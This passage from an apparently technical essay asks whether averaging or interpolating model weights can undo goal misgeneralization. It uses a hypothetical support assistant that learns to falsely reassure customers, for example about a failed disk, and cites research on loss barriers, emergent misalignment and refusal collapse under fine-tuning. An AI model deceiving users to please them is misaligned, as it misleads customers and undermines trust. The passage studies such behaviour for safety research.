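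Researchers also disagree about how much diversity explains outside such artificial data. *Rich feature learning via diversification* identifies it as the main reason that methods for extracting more features do well under distribution shift. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* cites support from Zhang and Bottou, who found that a group of small networks did much better under shift than one larger network with similar accuracy on ordinary data. It also cites Abe and colleagues, who argue that the performance of such groups under shift mostly follows from their performance on ordinary data, which would mean that feature diversity explains less of it.

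### When the fine-tuned model is overconfident

An average of two models gives more influence to the one with larger scores. Lin and colleagues represent overconfidence by multiplying all of one network's scores by a constant. If the scores are 2, 1 and 1, multiplying them by five leaves the network's choice unchanged but raises its confidence in that choice from 58% to 99%. In the example with two invariant and three spurious features per network, a multiplier above five makes the confident network decide almost every case, while the other mainly breaks ties. This lowers the average's accuracy at p = 0.9 from 0.973 to about 0.935.

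Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on ImageNet-A, where its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%. Lin and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by adding label smoothing and Mixup to fine-tuning. Label smoothing sets the training target for the right class below 100%, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Together they raised the interpolated model's average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

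The two changes also made the fine-tuned model itself more accurate, which might instead be why they helped. To check, the researchers kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and shrank its contribution, which gave 64.1%. But this is the same as choosing a smaller α, and they picked the best value separately for each test set. The result shows that the fine-tuned model had too much influence at α = 0.5, but not that better-calibrated confidence would help a developer who had already chosen α well.

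The most relevant measurement for goals concerns images that the original model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong. A model's margin on an image is the probability it gave the right class minus the highest probability it gave a wrong one. On average, the fine-tuned model's negative margin was larger in size than the original's positive margin after ordinary fine-tuning, but smaller after fine-tuning with label smoothing and Mixup. Interpolation corrected such errors on 13.4% of all test images with label smoothing and Mixup, up from 10.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

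Language models can also become overconfident after fine-tuning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared text-prediction models with the assistants made from them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the mean confidence of Google's Gemma-3 models rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Interpolation reversed part of this effect. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture with α = 0.7 reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on GPQA from 0.320 to 0.065. A fine-tune on support conversations is much narrower than the training Hu and colleagues studied, so it might raise confidence less, or mostly on a few kinds of reply.

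### When there are only two options

The animal example requires at least three possible answers. Suppose the support assistant can give the owner of the failed disk only two replies, the truth or a false reassurance. If two assistants both choose wrongly, they make the same choice, so their errors cannot cancel.

Let m0 be the original assistant's score for the truthful reply minus its score for the reassuring one, and let m1 be the same difference for the fine-tuned assistant. Averaging their outputs gives a margin of

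(1 − α)m0 + αm1

If m0 and m1 are both negative, their weighted average is negative for every α between 0 and 1. So averaging the outputs of two models that both choose the proxy can't produce the intended act, no matter how different the features behind their choices are.

If the original assistant gives the truthful reply, the result depends on the size of the two margins. Suppose its margin for the truthful reply is 0.2 and the fine-tuned assistant's margin for the reassuring one is 0.6. The averaged margin is 0.2(1 − α) − 0.6α, which is positive only while α is below 0.25. If the fine-tuned assistant's margin doubles to 1.2, its reply stays the same, but the limit on α falls to about 0.14, which nearly halves the share of the fine-tuning that the company can keep. At α = 0.5, which worked well for CLIP, the averaged model would give the falsely reassuring reply in both cases.

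A third reply gives the account more room. Suppose the original assistant is too cautious and usually declines to comment on hardware it can't inspect, while the fine-tuned one usually reassures. Averaging their scores, taken here as the logarithms of their probabilities, gives the following result in per cent:

| Assistant | Truth | Declines to comment | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 55 | 5 |
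| Fine-tuned | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| Average | 55 | 23 | 23 |

Telling the truth becomes the averaged assistant's most likely reply, although it was neither parent's first choice. By that measure, the assistant has improved on both parents. But if it picks replies according to their probabilities, it gives false reassurance 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the original, so it has also moved toward the proxy. A classifier that always gives its top answer wouldn't have this problem.

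For averaging to rescue the truthful answer, the fine-tuned assistant must also still give that answer considerable probability. If its probabilities were 10% for the truth, 5% for declining and 85% for false reassurance, the average would favour false reassurance by 36% to 35%.

### Shared cues count for more in weight averaging

The two-option argument holds strictly only for averaged outputs. In the mathematical model of Lin and colleagues, a network has one part that selects features and another that turns them into scores. Weight averaging averages both parts across the networks, so a feature that two networks share gets double weight in each part and counts four times as much as a feature that only one of them has. In output averaging, it counts only twice as much.

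This can change the result in either direction. Imagine two fine-tuned assistants whose cues each add one point to the truthful or the reassuring reply. In the first case below, they share two truthful cues and each has three reassuring cues of its own. In the second case, they share two reassuring cues and each has three truthful cues of its own. The points for truth and for reassurance, leaving out a common scale factor, are:

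| Case | One assistant | Outputs averaged | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful cues shared | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 8 to 6 |
| Reassuring cues shared | 3 to 2 | 6 to 4 | 6 to 8 |

The averaged assistant does the opposite of what both original assistants would do, telling the customer the truth in the first case and misleading him in the second.

Lin and colleagues use the same effect to explain why weight averaging often beats output averaging under distribution shift. They simulated pairs of networks. Each network had five invariant and 20 spurious features, and the two networks in a pair shared four invariant features and one spurious feature. Each network alone was about 94% accurate. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 98.9%, and averaging their weights raised it to 99.9%. Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks also share a larger fraction of their invariant features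 than of their spurious ones.

They tested it indirectly with CLIP. Weight averaging beat output averaging on the variants of ImageNet, where both parent models should have useful features in common. It had no such advantage on pictures of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the model few features useful for those pictures.

Fine-tuning several assistants on the same support conversations could easily produce the unfavourable pattern, because success is linked to a pleased customer in every run. The factor of four is probably too simple for a real language model, though. When Zaman and colleagues averaged BERT models that shared a shortcut, the shortcut remained but became slightly less effective. This result supports the prediction that a shared proxy survives, but not that it grows stronger.

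Interpolation with the original assistant is a different case. Lin and colleagues relate their model to a two-layer network through the changes that fine-tuning makes to each layer. Interpolation multiplies each change by α, so in their expansion the effect of a change to either layer alone is also multiplied by α. An effect that needs changes to both layers is multiplied by α², so only a quarter of it remains at α = 0.5.

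In the example with margins of 0.2 and −0.6, fine-tuning lowered the margin by 0.8. If all of that drop required changes to both layers, the interpolated margin would be 0.2 − 0.8α², and the model would keep preferring the truthful reply until α reached 0.5 instead of 0.25. This is the most favourable version of the example. If the two kinds of effect moved the margin in opposite directions, the limit could be lower than 0.25.

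### What would count as a feature of a goal?

The separate features of a goal are less obvious than those of a dog photograph, such as fur and background. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides a simple example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered them a choice of two new objects, a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

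When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem, although their training had differed only in its random seed, which set the starting weights and the mazes. The researchers traced the difference to how the agents received images. A computer represents yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either colour. Agents that relied on different colours did equally well in training but pursued different objects in the test.

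The study also found rare exceptions. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in red, green and blue, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze skilfully. Averaging is well suited to removing an unusual proxy like this, because the other agents would outweigh it unless its scores were much larger.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not average their agents' weights, and doing so would probably fail because the agents started from different random weights. Their results show that a goal can depend on a cue that varies between runs, as the feature-diversity account requires. They also show that runs can agree on a proxy, since most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

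For the support assistant, the cues might include a customer's thanks, a high rating, a calm tone and no second complaint. If the tendency to please is a collection of habits tied to such cues, different runs could learn different habits, and averaging could weaken each of them. The account fits less well if the tendency is a goal in the stricter sense used by Ngo and colleagues, where the model predicts which action will lead to a favoured outcome. A model that represented "the customer is pleased" as one outcome and used it to choose every reply would have a single cue, however varied its replies were.

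### Whether the errors are independent

The calculations also assume that spurious features fail independently. At p = 0.9, the chance that three independent features all indicate a particular wrong class is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the three always changed together, the chance would be 30%.

Suppose all six spurious features in the earlier example have a common cause and change together, as if they were a single feature. They indicate the right class 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. When they indicate a wrong class, it outscores the right class, which has only the invariant features' points, by three to two in a single network and by six to four in the average. Accuracy is therefore 40% both before and after averaging, whereas averaging raises it from 86.5% to 97.3% when the features fail independently.

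The cues that go with pleasing customers probably have a common cause. When a frightened customer asks for good news, a false answer that pleases him can bring thanks, a high rating and a calm reply together. Honesty and pleasing the customer can also conflict when someone asks whether an expired warranty still covers her laptop. An assistant that has learned to please is likely to make the same kind of mistake in both conversations, whereas an image classifier misled by grass in one photograph may be misled by a different cue, such as brown fur, in the next.

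Even in the mathematical model, the errors within one class are not independent. A shift fixes what each spurious feature indicates for every member of the class, so a network usually gets nearly all the dogs right or nearly all of them wrong. The 97.3% figure is an average over many possible shifts. Weight averaging makes it less likely that a shift will cause a disastrous failure, but it doesn't make the failure less severe when it occurs. A company that releases its assistant to a single group of customers would need to know how bad that failure could be.

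### The best case for the account

The account is most promising if the original assistant has many partial cues to the intended goal and fine-tuning leaves most of them in place. In earlier training, the assistant might have learned separately to admit uncertainty, correct false beliefs, warn about lost data and avoid promises it can't keep. Each of these would support telling the customer about his disk, and fine-tuning on a few months of support conversations would be unlikely to remove them all.

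Some evidence suggests that networks keep useful features even when their outputs are wrong. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues cite several studies which found that networks may already have learned good enough features for unfamiliar data. They also conclude from their own theoretical analysis that standard training produces both spurious and invariant features. If the same is true of the support assistant, the cues for solving problems may still be present after fine-tuning, though outweighed by the cues for pleasing customers. Interpolation could then restore the balance without recreating the problem-solving cues.

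In this best case, an interpolated assistant could beat both parents on open questions where each tends to give a different bad reply. The advantage should shrink as the test allows fewer wrong answers. In a forced choice between truth and reassurance, it should disappear wherever both parents choose reassurance, unless the weights combine in a way that averaging outputs would not reproduce. If the original assistant already tells the truth about the disk, the parents share no failure to repair, and the account predicts at most that the interpolated assistant will keep telling the truth while α is small enough. The more confident the fine-tuned assistant has become, the smaller α must be.

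## Can models that behave differently under shift be averaged at all?

Both accounts make predictions about models partway between two others, and those predictions matter only if such models work. Some don't, such as the average of the two input-doubling networks with weights (2, 1) and (−1, −2). If loss were usually high between an honest assistant and a version that had learned to please, averaging the two would just produce an assistant that performs poorly.

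### Measuring a loss barrier

A loss barrier is a rise in loss along the straight line between two models. To measure one, a researcher chooses a set of test examples and computes both models' loss on it. She then builds interpolated models at evenly spaced values of α and computes their loss on the same examples. From each result she subtracts the value that a straight line between the two endpoint losses would give at that α. The largest difference is the height of the barrier:

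barrier = maximum over α of [L(α) − (1 − α)L(0) − αL(1)]

where L(α) is the loss of the interpolated model. For the two doubling networks, take an input of 1 and let the loss be the squared distance from the right output, 2. The loss is 0 at both ends, 2.85 a quarter of the way along and 5.06 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 5.06 high.

The subtraction matters when one endpoint is worse than the other. If the loss rises steadily from 1 to 3, there is no barrier, even though every interpolated model is worse than the first endpoint. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) makes this explicit and applies the formula at 51 points along each line. Whether two models have a barrier between them can also depend on the test examples.

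### Copies that learned different shortcuts

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for barriers between copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

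Each task also had a diagnostic test set. For MNLI, it was the part of HANS with sentence pairs that share words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words gets these wrong. The QQP set contained questions with their words reordered, and the CoLA set contained sentences from different linguistics papers.

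The researchers grouped the models using only the barriers between them on ordinary test data. They then compared the groups' average scores. The scores for QQP and CoLA use scales on which 1 is perfect:

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, misleading shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary questions | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
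| CoLA, ordinary sentences | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other papers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, models that differed by half a point on ordinary pairs differed by 20 points on the misleading ones. Loss stayed low along the line between models in the same group, but between groups, loss on ordinary pairs rose and accuracy fell. Juneja and colleagues call these loss barriers large but show their heights only in plots. On QQP, further training did not bring the groups together, and models near the centre of the weaker group moved deeper into it.

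The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. For CoLA, the smaller group was a single model out of 48. On QQP, ordinary scores separated the groups more clearly than diagnostic scores, so the barriers there may reflect general quality more than strategy. Even the better MNLI group got 70% of the misleading pairs wrong, which is worse than guessing, so the barrier did not separate models that used the shortcut from those that avoided it.

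Such barriers also depend on the model. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pre-trained for longer, showed barriers of similar size but no clear groups. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 on MNLI with different seeds and found good connectivity. When they trained only small inserted modules from different random starting weights, performance dropped sharply between the endpoints.

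### When a barrier implies different mechanisms

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines two models as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes to their inputs. A model is invariant to a change in one attribute, such as an image's background, if changing only that attribute in every test image does not raise its loss. A model that uses an animal's shape is therefore dissimilar to one that uses the background, even if they score equally well on ordinary photographs.

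"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if the straight line between two well-trained models has a barrier, the models are mechanistically dissimilar. It shows this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and supports it with experiments on larger networks. The conjecture excludes barriers caused by the network's symmetries. The two doubling networks need this exception, because multiplying the first weight by −½ and dividing the second by −½ turns (2, 1) into (−1, −2) without changing any output.

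The conjecture works in one direction only, so a line without a barrier doesn't show that two models use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues say dissimilar models might be connected if their mechanisms are about equally complex. A developer who finds no barrier between an assistant and its fine-tuned version therefore can't conclude that the fine-tuned version still has the intended goal.

Their experiments also tested whether fine-tuning removes a misleading cue. They trained an image classifier on small pictures, 60% of which contained a box whose position revealed the right label. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The accuracies in per cent were:

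| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the right position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Right box, picture replaced | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier could recognise objects without the box but still followed the box when there was one. The second method, which Lubana and colleagues designed, moves the model to where a barrier separates it from the original and trains it to represent pictures similarly with or without the box. This almost completely removed its reliance on the box. In related tests, fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually left the model connected to the original and still dependent on the box, while a large rate produced a barrier and a model that ignored the box.

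The result is mildly encouraging for the support assistant. The pictures without boxes did not train the classifier to stop using the box, and the support conversations likewise do not train the assistant to stop being honest, so its honesty could also survive a gentle fine-tune. But the box was a much easier cue than the object in the picture, which may be why the classifier followed the box when the two conflicted. Pleasing a customer may similarly be easier than solving his problem, so the assistant may favor pleasing him when those goals conflict.

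### The line back to the original model

The barriers that Juneja and colleagues found lie between two fine-tuned models. Interpolating between a fine-tuned model and its own original follows a different line, and a barrier on one line doesn't imply a barrier on the other.

A two-weight network that should copy its input shows why. Suppose the original weights are (1, 1) and two fine-tuning runs end at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). All three networks copy the input exactly, because each pair of weights multiplies to 1. With an input of 1 and squared error, the barrier between the original and either fine-tuned network is 0.016, while the barrier between the two fine-tuned networks is 0.316, about 20 times as high. Each weight moved in opposite directions in the two runs, so the fine-tuned networks are farther from each other than from the original. The locality term of the variance account penalises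 that distance.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that low-loss lines are more plausible, though not guaranteed, between language models with a long shared training history. Measurements on recent models mostly agree. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) interpolates between pre-trained language models and versions with further training, and measures how well each mixture predicts text. It found no barrier for two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Loss fell steadily, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats, from the further-trained version to the original, so the original gave the correct next piece of text roughly 4% to 9% more probability.

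A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, was an exception. Interpolating only its last block of layers produced a loss barrier of about 2.76 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct text by a factor of about 16, while interpolating its middle blocks produced no such barrier. A computer maker should therefore check the loss along the interpolation line for its own model.

### Chat models and reinforcement learning

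Researchers have also measured these lines in chat models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained two versions of the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading questions. One version used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and the other used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that earn more reward.

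Training with evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost unrelated direction. Even so, accuracy at three points between the two trained models stayed close to or above the straight line between their scores. Along the paths that interpolation uses, from the original chat model to each trained model, accuracy rose quickly toward the GRPO model and more gradually toward the other.

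*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. During reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the weights of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters moved along fairly straight lines. If training follows a nearly straight path, interpolated models resemble earlier checkpoints from the same run, which worked.

One reported barrier in a chat model is doubtful. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same collection of mathematics solutions. They found no barriers between most of the resulting models, but reported a sharp one between RIFT, which weights solutions by their reward, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Past the midpoint, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64.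 However, 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss, and the RIFT model's is 2.25. If the 7.06 was measured three quarters of the way from RIFT to DPO, a straight line between the two models' losses would give 7.04 at that point, so there would be almost no barrier.

The DPO model had by far the highest loss but also the highest accuracy, solving 93.5% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with about 88% for the others. Loss along a line in weight space reflects only the behaviour being scored, which here was how readily a model gave the bare final answer straight after the question. The DPO model had a high loss because it tended to write out a long solution first.

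### What low loss leaves open

The same limitation is more serious for goals. Suppose the support assistant's loss on held-out support conversations falls smoothly from 1.6 to 1.2 as α goes from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with two possible replies, the assistant switches at α = 0.25 from telling the owner of the failed disk the truth to reassuring him. The loss doesn't show this switch, because both goals fit the support conversations and the loss can be low whichever goal determines the reply.

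Juneja and colleagues observed this separation between loss and strategy directly. They built curved paths between the two MNLI groups along which ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but loss on the misleading pairs peaked along the way. On the straight lines between the groups, ordinary loss peaked but loss on the misleading pairs did not.

The same can happen with a language model's refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for only ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested models along the line from the original weights in the direction of that fine-tuning. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed quickly, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A developer who had tested only those abilities would have concluded that the whole line was safe.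 But Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that refusals stayed stable for some distance along the line from Llama 2's chat model toward its pre-trained version.

We couldn't infer a model's goal from high loss either. A model on top of a loss barrier has lost some of its competence, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes models that lack the required capability.

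### Do other training schedules find a better solution?

If models with different goals can reach the same low loss, a different way of training might reach that loss with better behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which makes it broadly misaligned. They varied the learning-rate schedule over about 300 steps. In some runs the rate declined smoothly. In others it restarted or repeatedly rose and fell, which might move the model into a different low-loss region.

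They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. On questions designed to elicit harmful answers, the largest difference was 14.4 points with 24 questions and 1.5 with all 320. On general questions from users, it fell from 9.9 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200. Choosing the largest of many differences favours chance results, so even identical solutions would show a gap, and that gap would shrink with more questions, as it did here.

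Training loss predicted alignment much better than the choice of schedule did. On the 320 questions, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs that learned the financial advice more thoroughly tended to be more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. Interpolating between the runs could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but they did not do this.

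*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn a harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient. If so, ordinary training would tend to find the broad solution whatever the schedule. Averaging several such runs would probably produce a coherent model, but the variance account predicts that the misalignment would remain, because the runs share it and it is therefore bias rather than variance.

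## Do the accounts hold for the abilities of language models and robot policies?

Low loss along the path between an original model and its fine-tuned version makes interpolation possible, but the mixture is worth using only if it is better than either model in some way. The midpoint between the original and fine-tuned CLIP models was more accurate than both. Researchers have since tried interpolation on language models and robot policies, mostly to see how much ability survives fine-tuning. These results test the variance and feature-diversity accounts outside image classification. Nearly all of them measure task success, which doesn't show whether a model kept its intended goals, because an assistant whose only goal is to please customers can also succeed at its task.

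### The alignment tax

Preference training teaches an assistant to give answers that people rate highly, but it often makes the model worse at other things. This loss is called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax and tried to reduce it by interpolation. The paper has the same first author as the feature-diversity account and extends its mathematics, so it is the most direct application of that theory to language models.

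The researchers made their original model by training OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained it for up to ten rounds to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and for translation from French kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

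They compared interpolation with early stopping, penalties for moving away from the original model's weights or outputs, training a small adapter, and a method based on a moving average of the weights. Each method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat, and interpolation had a better trade-off than nearly all the others. They also mixed pre-training text back into the training data, using up to four times as much of it as preference data. This beat interpolation on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation.

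The paper recommends a ratio of 0.2 and reports that it lowers the tax with no loss of alignment performance. In the paper's formula, α is the share of the preference-trained weights, so a ratio of 0.2 would keep only a fifth of the change from preference training. It would be surprising if that preserved all of the benefit, and 0.2 may instead be the original model's share. The two readings give very different models, so a developer should test both before relying on the number.

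Lin and colleagues also tried a variant that gives each third of the network its own ratio. They applied it to two public chat models, with the three ratios averaging 0.2. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against its own, and the other scores measure the abilities that preference training tends to harm:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
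| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, interpolated | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, interpolated | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, which wouldn't happen if interpolation only traded one kind of performance for another. But the improvements in win rate are small. The test has 805 instructions, so 1.2 points is about ten answers and 0.2 points is about two. The table also leaves out the models from before preference training, so it doesn't show whether the mixtures beat both endpoints.

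The researchers chose the three ratios that made the mixture most likely to reproduce about 2,000 highly rewarded answers written by the preference-trained model. If that model had learned a proxy goal, such as pleasing people, and its answers reflected that goal, this method would favour ratios that preserved it.

### Similar tasks and different features

To explain why interpolation worked, Lin and colleagues extended the feature-counting model to two tasks. One network has learned the first task and another the second. Each uses n features, of which n_o are common to both networks. As before, p is the probability that a feature becomes unreliable under distribution shift. The theory compares two cases, one where the tasks have the same set of possible answers and one where they have no answers in common. Proposition 5.1 states that averaging improves accuracy more in the first case, by

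F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p)√n)

where F converts the right answer's expected lead into an accuracy. The second term is the accuracy of one network, and the first is the accuracy of the average when the tasks share their answers. If the tasks have no answers in common, averaging leaves the accuracy on each unchanged.

For example, with two classes, 20 features per network and p = 0.9, a single network is right 67.3% of the time. The average is right 73.7% of the time if the networks share no features, 69.8% if they share half, and no more often than a single network if they share all. The proposition therefore predicts that averaging helps most when the tasks are similar and the networks rely on different features.

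The formula seems to overstate the gain, because it is the one for averaging outputs. The paper defines its averaged model by averaging weights, which makes a shared feature count four times as much as an unshared one. With that weighting, the first term becomes

F((1 − p)(2n + 2n_o) / √(2n + 14n_o))

and the gain disappears once the networks share half their features. If they share 15 of 20, the average is right 67.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single network.

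The theory also suggests that averaging should help in a language model's early layers. These layers represent words and simple patterns, which matter both for translating French and for answering helpfully, so the two tasks should be most similar there. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and interpolated one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after preference training. Interpolating the first eight layers raised both the reward and the ability scores. They found the same pattern in models trained with two other preference methods, DPO and PPO.

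This result is the study's best evidence for the feature-diversity account, since one would expect undoing part of the preference training to lower the reward. The variance account can also explain it if preference training added random errors to the early layers. The experiment did not measure which features the two models shared, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The support assistant fits neither of the proposition's two cases. It resembles the first in that solving a customer's problem and pleasing him draw on the same set of possible replies. But in the first case, the two tasks also have the same right answer for every input. In the failed-disk example, the intended goal and the proxy require opposite replies, so a feature that helps with one can hurt performance on the other.

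### One attempt or many

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten passes and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

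Success on a single attempt kept improving throughout training, but success within 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier. Dang and colleagues interpolated between the weights of the final checkpoint and those from the end of the first pass through the training data. Some mixtures beat the final checkpoint on single attempts and the early checkpoint on many attempts. An equal mixture generally worked well. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it did 5% to 7% better than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many attempts.

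Both of the models mixed in this experiment had already trained on the mathematics data, so the result applies to mixing two stages of fine-tuning, not to mixing a fine-tuned model with the original. The result also held for broader training, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, was fine-tuned for five passes through 114,000 solutions in mathematics, science and coding. Mixing its final checkpoint with the one from the third pass improved both measures on problems from a mathematics competition.

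The paper explains the gain with an upper limit on average success within K attempts:

average success ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(K/2)

Here b is the average error rate on a single attempt, and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves one and never solves the other averages 50%, whether it gets one attempt per problem or four. A model that solves each problem half the time also averages 50% with one attempt, but 94% with four. Fine-tuning moved Gemma toward the first pattern. Interpolation evened out its success rates across problems and lowered its average error. Sampling answers more randomly also evened out the success rates, but it raised the average error.

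The paper calls b the bias and v the variance, but both describe one model's results across different problems. The variance account is about differences between training runs on the same input. The finding that interpolation lowers both b and v therefore isn't evidence that averaging removes an error shared by every run.

More even success rates are useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one. But a customer usually gets one reply, so the computer maker would want every reply to be honest. By that measure, uneven rates are better. An assistant that is always honest about disks and never about warranties gives four honest replies out of four on half of these topics, while one that is honest half the time on each topic does so only 6% of the time. The second assistant's dishonesty might be easier to notice in testing, but the company could not rely on it on any topic.

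Dang and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning in a simplified setting where several actions earn the full reward and one earns nothing. They proved that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, two standard training methods eventually produce a model that takes a single rewarded action almost every time. Chance affects which action it is, because an action that happens to earn reward early becomes more likely to be tried again. With the penalty, one of the methods keeps the rewarded actions in their original proportions.

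If honest and merely pleasing replies earned the same reward, chance could similarly decide which habit an assistant developed. The variance account predicts that averaging several runs would help in this case. But real rewards are unlikely to be equal, and a slight advantage for pleasing replies would push every run toward them.

### Robot policies

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested RETAIN, a method that interpolates between a policy's weights before and after fine-tuning. They started with a general policy for a robot arm, trained on 76,000 recorded episodes and a large amount of other robot data, and fine-tuned it on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or about 100 of putting plates in a rack.

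Each set of demonstrations came from a single environment. The researchers tested the policies in that environment and in scenes with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and camera positions. They tried three values of α (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), chose the one that performed best in one unfamiliar scene, and then measured performance in two others.

Other fine-tuning methods scored 70% to 80% in the familiar environment but averaged 30% to 50% in the unfamiliar scenes. In those scenes, RETAIN scored more than 60% with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard, beating both the original and the fine-tuned policies. It also did about as well as the original policy on 44 trials of other tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a carrot in a bowl. The best results came from a version whose fine-tuning data included some of the original training data.

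Yadav and colleagues repeated the plate experiment with three starting policies, trained on 20,000 episodes, on 76,000, and on the same 76,000 plus the other robot data. In unfamiliar scenes, the advantage of interpolation over fine-tuning alone grew with the amount of earlier training. In the familiar environment, interpolation made little difference to performance. The benefit was also smaller in a simulator, where the original policy had trained on only 5,300 episodes.

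Both theories can account for this, because a better-trained original would have more useful features to contribute and would probably also make smaller random errors. Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the method works.

The simulator results also show that an original model can help with a task it can't perform. Mixtures close to the original policy scored almost nothing on the new tasks, yet mixing some of its weights into the fine-tuned policy made that policy more reliable. The original presumably contributed more basic abilities, such as recognising objects in unfamiliar positions. An original assistant could contribute knowledge about disks in the same way, but that knowledge wouldn't supply a tendency to tell the truth if the assistant had never had one.

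As in the OpenLLaMA experiment, some parts of the network mattered more than others. Interpolating only the robot policy's language-model component worked about as well as interpolating all of the policy's weights. For the components that process images and generate movements, the fully fine-tuned weights gave the best results.

### When a return toward the original does not help

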